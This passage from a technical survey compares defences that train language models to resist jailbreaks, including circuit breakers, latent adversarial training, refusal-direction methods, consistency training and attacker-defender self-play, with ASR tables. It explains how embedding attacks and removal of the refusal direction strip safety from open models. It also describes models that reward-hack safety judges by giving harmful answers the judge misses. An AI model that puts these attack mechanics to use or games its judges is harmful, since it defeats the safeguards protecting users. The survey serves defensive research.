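Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier to read its activations and stop the answer when it detects harm. On Llama 3, this cut average ASR over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at the same rate of over-refusal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from harmful answers being easy to recognise from the model's activations. However, the attacks in this comparison did not try to fool the classifier, and an adaptive attack might be able to.

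### The re-evaluation

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious of the embedding results because an attacker who can change embeddings without limit should be able to make a model produce almost anything. Such attacks had also broken every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tried. Schwinn and Geisler's improved embedding attack raised ASR from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama 3.

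The same attack also reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to this defence. Since the attacker has to feed numbers directly into the model, Schwinn and Geisler consider the threat mainly relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download. For other models they recommend the attack as a sanity check, because a defence that appears to withstand it has probably been tested against a badly tuned version.

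It is less clear how much usable help the attacker gets. Schwinn and Geisler used the HarmBench judge and found one mistaken success among the 20 responses they read. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attacks on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded on 90% of requests according to the HarmBench judge, but on only 29% according to StrongREJECT. They think the HarmBench judge relies too much on the opening of a response and overlooks later nonsense, which circuit-broken models tend to produce. Even so, 29% is three times the original estimate. Text attacks exposed a similar overestimate of robustness, with the success rate rising from 2% to 50% when the attack aimed at expected harm.

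### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the attack step of CAT but lets the attack alter activations in the middle of the network, either in addition to the embeddings or instead of them. The hope is that deeper layers represent ideas rather than particular words, so one perturbation there could have the same effect as many different prompts.

In the targeted form, which Sheshadri and colleagues proposed, each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $t$ and a refusal $s$. The attack step looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

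$$-\log p_\theta(t \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(s \mid x, \delta)\bigr),$$

which is R2D2's toward and away terms with the two answers swapped. The model then trains on those terms in their usual form. Moving the perturbation into the activations therefore hasn't removed the target response, which appears in both steps. The harmful answers came from Zephyr 7B and vary from request to request, so they are at least more diverse than one stock opening.

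The two losses mirror each other, but the game isn't zero-sum. Of the three invented perturbations used earlier to compare attacks, this attack would select the same one as CAT's attack. The model still refuses 60% of the time under that perturbation, which makes it the easiest of the three for the defender.

In the older, untargeted form of LAT, the attack makes the refusal as unlikely as possible, so it needs no harmful answer as a target. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama 3 8B. The untargeted form did less damage to the model's general abilities and gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling. Perhaps its perturbations often only confused the model.

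Training the same model with the toward and away terms but no attack step cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 13.5% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 3.9%, but raised PAIR's from 8.9% to 14.3%. Adding attacks on both embeddings and activations lowered the three rates to 6.8%, 0.9% and 3.3%. Adversarial training clearly helped, but Sheshadri and colleagues trained no Llama 3 model with embedding attacks alone, so the figures don't show how much the activation attacks contributed.

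### Removing the refusal direction

Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. To find it, one averages the activations over harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts. If $\hat r$ is this difference scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

removes it from the activations $h$. With $\hat r = (1, 0)$, for example, (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The model then has trouble telling that a request is harmful, and often complies.

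In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four different jailbreak attacks all shifted the activations roughly opposite to this direction. Resetting the component along $\hat r$ to its usual value for harmful requests mostly stopped the attacks from working. If many attacks work by suppressing the same signal, a defender can imitate them by removing it, without a search or a target response.

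Their method, ReFAT, does this on harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. The loss is the plain likelihood of the refusal plus a utility term. Because the activations change during training, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps. The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over three judges:

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Removing the refusal direction | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
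|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

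ReFAT's biggest advantage is against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trained on. Its result against PAIR is more interesting, because it beat CAT on all three models without training on rewritten requests. The two methods were about equal against GCG. These results support the idea that different attacks share a mechanism, but some jailbreaks evidently use another one. Yu and colleagues noticed that the GCG prompts that still worked often made the model switch to another language or to slang, whereas the requests used to define the refusal direction were in plain English.

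ReFAT also requires less compute than R2D2 and CAT. Yu and colleagues report a reduction of about 1,700 times relative to R2D2, counting forward and backward passes. However, their table lists 2,572 passes for R2D2 and 2.5 for ReFAT, a factor of about 1,030. The higher figure matches the ratio of forward passes alone. CAT requires about nine times as many passes as ReFAT.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over more, so that removing one would no longer matter. In a Llama 2 7B trained with untargeted LAT, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the ordinary chat model and 49% after training on perturbed embeddings.

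This concentration has a benefit and a drawback. The LAT model resisted better when Abbas and colleagues removed a refusal direction computed from the ordinary model. When they removed each model's own direction, the LAT model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model and 38.1% for the one trained on embeddings. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error, so LAT may not have made this weakness worse, but it clearly did worse than the simpler method of training on embeddings. Removing the LAT model's direction was also the most effective attack on all three models. Anyone who downloads a model can compute its own direction, so for open models the results from removing each model's own direction matter more.

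Both kinds of LAT, and ReFAT, use one perturbation at a time. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces only a narrow range of bad behaviour, while real jailbreaks lead to role play, code, other languages and so on. Their attack step learns several perturbations of an early layer together, rewarding them for shifting a later layer strongly and in different directions. The reward is the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts. For two shifts of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

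The attack doesn't need a harmful answer to aim for, and Chen, Wang and colleagues report more varied harmful outputs and better robustness than with earlier forms of LAT. But a large shift doesn't necessarily produce harmful output, so some of the perturbations may only make the model incoherent. The outer step still trains the model towards a refusal, as in untargeted LAT.

### The triplet loss

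Simko and colleagues return to circuit breakers and add the destination that rerouting lacks. Their loss comes from face recognition, where a triplet loss trains a network to place two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people. For a harmful text $i$, with old activations $h_i$ and new ones $h'_i$, it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ d(h'_i, \bar h') - d(h'_i, h_i) + m\bigr),$$

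where $d$ is a distance, $\bar h'$ is the average of the new activations over a batch of harmful texts, and $m$ is a margin. Suppose that the margin is 4 and the new activations are 3 away from the average and 5 away from the old ones. The loss is then 2, and it reaches zero once the second distance exceeds the first by 4. A matching term for harmless text keeps the activations near their old values and away from the harmful average, and a KL penalty protects the model's outputs.

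Harmful texts thus end up close together, which should make the model respond to all of them similarly. The loss doesn't specify that response, which could be a refusal or gibberish.

The margin also stops the loss from rewarding ever larger distances, which is a problem with RepBend, another method derived from circuit breakers. Scores on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 49% with RepBend but stayed above 74% with the triplet loss.

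A second version adds an attack step, because a plain harmful request may not produce harmful activations in a model that already refuses it. A small network inserted between two layers is trained to make harmful responses likely, and the triplet loss is then applied to the resulting activations. This version therefore uses the target-likelihood loss again, but only in the attack step.

The results against embedding attacks depend heavily on how one configures the attack. Simko and colleagues tried six configurations on Llama 3 8B with 41 requests. The table shows the lowest, mean and highest ASR in percent over the six:

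| Defence | HarmBench judge: lowest | Mean | Highest | StrongREJECT: lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 77 | 98 | 24 | 53 | 73 |
| RepBend | 2 | 25 | 37 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Circuit breakers | 27 | 39 | 54 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Triplet | 17 | 24 | 32 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Triplet with attack step | 10 | 24 | 41 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

(The paper's headings for StrongREJECT's success rate and its average score appear to have changed places. These columns follow the text, and their values are whole numbers of requests out of 41.)

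Testing RepBend with only one configuration could have given a result as low as 2% or as high as 37%. A real attacker can try all six configurations, which break different requests. Simko and colleagues therefore also counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. By StrongREJECT, 29% of requests were broken for circuit breakers, 12% for the triplet loss and 5% for the triplet loss with the attack step. By the HarmBench judge, the figures were 90%, 66% and 76%. The triplet loss does better than circuit breakers by either judge, but it looks robust only by StrongREJECT.

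The reported improvement over circuit breakers is a drop from 29% to 5% against embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% against a text attack aimed at expected harm. These figures come from different versions of the defence and different judges. With the attack step, the second drop is from 14% to 4%, which is still large. On Mistral 7B, the triplet loss also beat circuit breakers, but the model remained easier to attack than Llama.

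### Activation consistency training

The last method, from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), uses pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain request $x$ and a version $x'$ that wraps it in a jailbreak. It trains the model to treat both alike, which requires neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. The training can use outputs, by teaching the model to answer $x'$ as it answered $x$ before this training, or it can use activations.

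Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, apply the activation version to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{k \in K} \bigl\| h_\theta(x')_{\ell,k} - h_{\theta_0}(x)_{\ell,k} \bigr\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and $K$ contains the tokens that both prompts share at the end. These are usually about six markers from the chat template, just before the model starts its reply. By then the model has read the whole prompt, so the activations there can already reflect a decision to refuse. The output version has to train on hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, while this one stops before the reasoning begins.

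The frozen model's activations replace the safe response as the training target. If the frozen model would have complied with the plain request, the trained model will learn to comply with the jailbreak too, so the method only extends existing refusals. Even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer to both prompts, because the model can still attend to the jailbreak text while generating.

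For each of five models, Shah and colleagues trained on about 100 pairs plus 100 harmless prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against every defended model. The attacker was a language model whose reward was a judge's score, so it adapted to the defence and didn't rely on a target response. It had 40 attempts at each request. The table gives ASR in percent for fixed jailbreaks and for the learned attackers, and accuracy on MMLU:

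| Model | Fixed: no defence | Activations | Outputs | Learned: no defence | Activations | Outputs | MMLU: no defence | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12 | 5 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83 | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63 | 0 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63 | 2 | 51 | 100 | 14 | 36 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74 | 11 | 14 | 88 | 33 | 57 | 70 | 67 | 69 |
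| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 15 | 76 | 70 | 74 |

Training on activations did at least as well as training on outputs against every learned attacker, and much better against most. These are the strongest results in this family of methods because the attackers were trained against the defence and had many tries. But the attackers were fairly small models trained on only 15 requests, so a better-resourced attacker might succeed more often. Training on activations also lowered MMLU scores by three to eight points, and MMLU can miss over-refusal, as it did with R2D2.

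The same approach was much less secure against prompt injection. Learned attackers still succeeded on 37% to 96% of examples after activation training, though they succeeded less often than after output training on four of the five models.

Shah and colleagues also replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs followed the reasoning they were given. This suggests that after activation training, refusal is determined before the reasoning starts.

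The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of failure. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that several activation-based losses worked on jailbreaks in non-reasoning models but didn't help against prefilling attacks, even when the models were trained directly on those attacks. Output training eliminated the extra compliance these attacks caused. Activation training probably failed because the prefilled text comes after the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the shared tokens before that text are the same with and without it, and the loss has nothing to correct. In long conversations where a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, activation training made Gemma 3 27B less stable and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

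The defence may also be easy to remove from an open model. Shah and colleagues found that activation training shifted the activations in roughly one direction. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. They didn't test gradient-based attacks, which could presumably exploit this.

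## What changes when a judge's verdict is the training signal?

Shah and colleagues tested their defence with learned attackers whose reward was a judge's score. A defender can also train on such a score, and then neither attacker nor defender needs a fixed target response. The attacker, a language model, rewrites a request. The defender, which can be the same model in a second role, answers it, and a judge scores the answer. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that worked, and the defender more likely to give answers like those the judge scored well.

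Training on a judge's verdict is close to training on expected harm, because it makes a harmful answer less likely whatever its wording, if the model produces that answer during training and the judge flags it as harmful.

The attacker makes harmful answers common enough to learn from. If a model answers a plain request harmfully one time in 1,000, a batch of 32 responses has about a 3% chance of containing a harmful one. If a rewritten prompt raises the rate to 30%, a typical batch contains about ten.

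### A zero-sum game with one model

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a harmful or harmless request in a misleading way that keeps the original intent. It then answers the new prompt without access to the attacker's reasoning. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter judge, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

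The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender's totals are:

| Judge's label for the prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

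The attacker receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the prompt in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the original request.

Including harmless requests discourages the defender from refusing everything. But the bottom right cell shows a weakness: if the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels the prompt harmless, the defender receives the same penalty for a harmful answer as for a refusal. The attacker then loses its reward for keeping the request in its category, which makes such prompts rarer but doesn't correct the defender's reward. Penalising harm more than wrong refusals would favour refusal in this case.

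### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches one, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never uses. In the theorem, an unsafe response has a reward of −1 and a safe one a reward between 0 and 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe response. An attacker who always used that prompt would give the defender a score of −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which never scores below zero. This contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

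The proof requires refusals to score at least zero. "Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

The theorem leaves out the rewards for format and for keeping the category. An appendix treats them as constraints on what each player may do and claims that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything defender that the proof relies on. The proof would need another defender known to be safe, such as one that refuses exactly the harmful prompts.

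The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. For a model that samples its responses, the same argument shows only that the average reward is at least zero. If a safe, helpful reply scores 1 and a harmful one scores -1, a model that gives a harmful answer 40% of the time still averages 0.2. At equilibrium, the model can't do this on prompts the attacker uses, because the defender could gain by refusing them. It may still do so on other prompts, where expected harm could be as high as one half.

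### What an adapting attacker adds

To test whether the attacker matters, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders with the same kind of reward on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives their results on Qwen2.5 7B in percent. HarmBench here means 1,500 jailbreak prompts that earlier attacks produced, mostly against other models. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests. AlpacaEval is the share of answers to ordinary prompts that a judge preferred to those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The utility term trains the model on its own earlier answers to harmless prompts.

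| Training | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 33.4 |
| Fixed prompts | 13.2 | 59.4 | 96.0 | 22.9 |
| Self-play | 7.6 | 31.8 | 96.0 | 20.7 |
| Fixed prompts with utility term | 15.9 | 56.6 | 95.5 | 35.6 |
| Self-play with utility term (Self-RedTeam) | 16.1 | 48.9 | 96.0 | 34.9 |

Without the utility term, self-play gave much better protection than fixed prompts, but both models became considerably worse at ordinary conversation. The utility term restored this ability but removed much of the protection. Self-play then had no advantage on HarmBench and a moderate one on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, self-play had a small advantage on HarmBench (6.4% against 8.4%) and a larger one on WildJailbreak (37.2% against 50.5%).

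Self-RedTeam lowered the success rates of attacks run directly on the trained 7B model, from 30.5% to 18.5% for PAIR and from 55.5% to 33.6% for AutoDAN. A multi-turn attack still succeeded on 80% of requests, down from 88%.

Self-play produced more varied attacks in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts relied on one tactic. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training an attacker and a defender together with a different reinforcement learning algorithm worked but tended to make the attacks less varied, which could leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar ones.

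Sharing weights between the attacker and defender can also interfere with the attacker's training. In Self-RedTeam runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused 25% of its rewriting tasks, presumably because the model's safety training carried over. With the Qwen models, the rate was about 0.1% or lower.

### Replaying old failures

Once the attacker moves on to a new kind of prompt, the defender stops practising on the old kind and may forget how to handle it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this by keeping a pool of past failures. Their method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), also uses one model for both roles. A judge scores each response from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance, and the rewards are

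$$r_{\mathrm{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}.$$

The attack and defence rewards always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues write the training objective as a weighted sum of the two, so with equal weights it is 1 whatever the model does. The method can therefore work only if each reward affects just the text the model wrote in the corresponding role.

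If the defender's reward falls below 0.5, the prompt goes into the pool. (Failed attacks have a pool of their own.) The priority of prompt $i$ for replay is

$$(1 - \bar r_i) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest reward on it, $n_i$ is the number of times it has come up again, and $N$ is the size of the pool, which settled at about 80. A prompt with a reward of 0 and seven replays has a priority of 2.05. One with a reward of 0.25 and no replays has a priority of 3.71. Since these are the only two rewards a prompt in the pool can have, the formula mostly favours whatever the model has practised least.

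A prompt leaves the pool when the defender's reward reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 3. But the paper's evaluation counts a score of 3 as a successful attack, so some prompts leave the pool while they still work. A stricter threshold would fix this.

In the reported results on Qwen2.5 7B, SSP cut the attack success rate from 85.2% to 1.7% for GCG and from 80.4% to 2.4% for PAIR. In the same comparison, the rates for a model trained with CAT were 26.2% and 31.4%. Without replay, SSP's rates were 4.7% and 5.5%, so most of the improvement came from self-play.

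These results need some caution. The evaluation judge follows the same scoring protocol as the training judge, so if the model has learned to exploit a flaw in that protocol, this would not be detected in the evaluation. All 5,000 training requests were also harmful, so a model that refused everything would earn the maximum defence reward. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe prompts in a test of over-refusal. Four other defences had higher rates, but Wang and colleagues don't give the model's rate before training. Its MMLU score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, a larger drop than most defences in earlier sections caused.

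### AdvGame and the swapped rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame, which replaces the shared weights, the absolute scores and the zero-sum rewards. The attacker and the defender are separate models, and a larger language model compares answers in pairs. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request. A judge rejects any version that changes the meaning.
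2. The defender, which sees only the rewritten versions, gives two answers to each.
3. The judge picks the better answer to each version. If the original request was harmless, the better answer is the one that complies more fully. If it was harmful, the better answer is the one that deflects more skilfully, by engaging with the topic and offering safe related information.
4. The judge compares the two winning answers to decide which version was the better attack.
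5. Both models train on their winning and losing texts, usually with DPO.

Step 4 judges the attacker by the standard that applies to the defender on the opposite kind of request. The attacker wins with the version of a harmful request that drew the more compliant answer, or the version of a harmless request that drew the stronger deflection. It therefore learns to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.

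The simpler choice would be to reverse the defender's preferences, as in a zero-sum game. The AdvGame team argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, since provoking gibberish would count as a win. Suppose the judge gives three responses to a harmful request these scores out of ten:

| Response | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
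| Skilful deflection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are invented, but the judge's instructions put unreadable text and full compliance in the same bottom band for deflection. The zero-sum attacker therefore gains nothing by eliciting a harmful answer rather than gibberish, and may learn to elicit whichever is easier. If that is gibberish, the defender would mostly learn to avoid gibberish. With swapped rewards, only the harmful answer earns the attacker a high reward. As with the surrogate losses of image classifiers, an attacker needs an objective that is high only when the attack has succeeded.

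The argument applies less well to Self-RedTeam because its rewards differ. WildGuard would presumably label a gibberish response as neither harmful nor a refusal. On a harmful prompt, such a response earns the attacker 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, it earns the attacker −2, the worst result. A zero-sum reward can therefore discourage the attacker from eliciting gibberish if the judge's labels distinguish it from harmful answers.

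AdvGame also has an equilibrium, but no theorem guarantees that the defender is safe there. A KL penalty keeps the defender near its original model, so harmful answers retain some probability. The best response also depends on whether the original request was harmful, which the defender has to infer from the rewritten prompt.

### Results on two models

The next table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam. In the AdvGame-GRPO variant, the judge scores each answer separately, and the model is trained directly on those scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first four columns give ASR in percent. HarmBench and WildJailbreak use ready-made prompts, while PAIR and GCG generate attacks against the trained model. "Disguised" is the percentage of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answers, and Arena-Hard measures the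 quality of answers to difficult user questions.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | PAIR | GCG | Disguised | XSTest answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 51.5 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
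| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 1.7 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 45.6 | 80.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 41.0 |

Qwen trained with AdvGame is much harder to jailbreak with readable prompts than Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam, and it answers ordinary questions better than the original model. MMLU scores barely changed. With ten tries per request, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests to the original Qwen and 11.3% of requests to the AdvGame-trained version.

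AdvGame has no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, whose prompts contain unreadable text. On Qwen, 25.3% of these attacks succeeded with AdvGame and 23.4% with Self-RedTeam, compared with 61.6% on the original model. The two methods were about equal on Llama. Both gave some protection even though neither had trained on this kind of attack. AdvGame deliberately trained on natural language only, and suggests catching unreadable prompts with a separate filter for improbable text.

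The Llama comparison is less reliable because the AdvGame team trained their own Self-RedTeam model for it, whereas they used the published model for Qwen. Their Llama version answered 72.8% of the disguised harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for theirs. AdvGame's lead in usefulness on Llama may therefore be partly due to poor training of the Self-RedTeam model.

AdvGame can also be compared on Llama with two older defences that train on fixed texts, circuit breakers and LAT, although these used Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. AdvGame's HarmBench rate of 7.4% is about the same as the 7.3% for circuit breakers and 7.0% for LAT. It did far better on Arena-Hard, scoring 41.0 compared with 22.1 and 20.7. But prompts with instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona succeeded 42% of the time against AdvGame, 1% against circuit breakers and never against LAT. On Llama, training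 on a judge's verdict therefore preserved usefulness better but did not make the model safer overall.

### Which change made the difference?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in too many ways for the headline result to support any one of them. The AdvGame team tested some of its components separately on Qwen:

| Change to AdvGame | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Persona prompts ASR | Arena-Hard |
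|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

The technical detail in the last row turned out to matter most. AdvGame normally generates its training texts with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights do. Without the averaging, AdvGame did worse on HarmBench than Self-RedTeam, even though it still had separate models, paired comparisons and swapped rewards.

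Training the attacker to jailbreak made almost no difference on HarmBench but roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared self-play with fixed prompts. An adapting attacker seems to help most on disguised versions of the kinds of request it practised on.

No experiment compares swapped with zero-sum rewards while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame-GRPO, since both use absolute scores and reinforcement learning. AdvGame-GRPO, which uses swapped rewards and separate models, had an attack success rate of 14.9% on HarmBench, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the full method. Its improvements over Self-RedTeam were larger on WildJailbreak and PAIR, but GCG succeeded against it more often. The judges also differed, with AdvGame-GRPO using a general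 model with 32 billion parameters and Self-RedTeam using the much smaller WildGuard.

The evidence conflicts on whether the attacker and defender should be separate models. AdvGame argues that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender. But when Wang and colleagues split SSP into two models, GCG's success rate on Qwen rose from 1.7% to 5.8% and PAIR's from 2.4% to 6.9%.

Part of the gap between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam may also come from the utility term. The AdvGame team measured 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, which is close to the 16.1% that Liu and colleagues report with the term and far from the 7.6% they report without it. AdvGame's main achievement may be a low ASR without the loss of conversational quality that self-play alone caused.

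### When the model learns to satisfy the judge

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines one form of it, in which a response passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. The paper is about choosing among finished responses, but training on a judge's verdict can produce the same failure.

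Suppose that under attack a model refuses 50% of the time, gives a harmful answer that the judge labels harmful 45% of the time, and gives a harmful answer that the judge labels safe 5% of the time. The reward is 1 for any response labelled safe, including refusals, and 0 otherwise. With the KL-penalised objective described earlier and $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response labelled safe by $e^5 \approx 148$. Refusals rise to 90%, and the harm rate measured by the judge falls from 45% to 0.5%. But undetected harm nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%, so the true harm rate falls only from 50% to about 10%.

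Training on a judge's verdict rewards harmful answers that the judge misclassifies as safe, whereas a fixed target only misses some harmful answers. The judge's accuracy on the trained model's own responses is therefore especially important.

AdvGame's experiments show possible signs of reward hacking. When the judge scored each answer separately, rewards during training looked better, but the finished model was less safe. A judge with 7 billion parameters likewise gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion. AdvGame suggests that the models may have been exploiting weak judges, but notes that the reward curves came from different judges and so aren't directly comparable. Separate scores may simply be noisier, because a judge can give two answers an 8 each and still pick the better one when it reads them together.

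A reward can also be wrong even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly. On harmful requests, AdvGame's judge gives a plain refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10, and an informative deflection that leaks minor operational details 6 or 7. The defender thus earns more for a small leak than for refusing. Deflections that leak nothing score highest, but this offsets the problem only if the model can write one. Self-RedTeam has the opposite bias and rewards refusing a harmful prompt more than answering it safely and informatively.

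Useless answers can also satisfy a safety judge. In tests of models that process both text and images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts unnecessary or templated refusals and generic or irrelevant replies as reward hacking. Giving such answers earns less reward when training includes harmless requests, which is one reason both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame include them.

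The attacker can exploit the judge too. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes attackers that earn high scores by drawing out unsafe text unrelated to the original request. To prevent this, it rewards the attacker only if the new prompt stays close enough to the request. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for keeping the prompt in the same category, which is a looser check because a prompt can change the subject completely and still be harmful. AdvGame's judge directly compares the meaning of the new prompt with that of the original request.

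Liu and colleagues offer three reasons to think Self-RedTeam's gains are real. First, training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, improved eight of eleven measures compared with training with WildGuard. Second, attacks run directly on the model succeeded less often according to judges that played no part in training. These are good reasons, although different judges can make the same mistakes. Third, several benchmarks come with their own labels, but those labels only identify which requests are harmful. A classifier is still needed to determine whether the model's response was a refusal or was harmful.

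AdvGame's evaluation also used GPT-4o, which was not a judge during training, so its results are more convincing than SSP's on this point. None of the three papers reports human labels for a sample of the trained defender's answers, which would be the most direct check for harm that the judges miss.

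## How should the success of an attack be measured?

An attack success rate describes a whole test, and the model is only one part of it. With $n$ harmful requests and up to $K$ responses to each, Nguyen and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\bigr],$$

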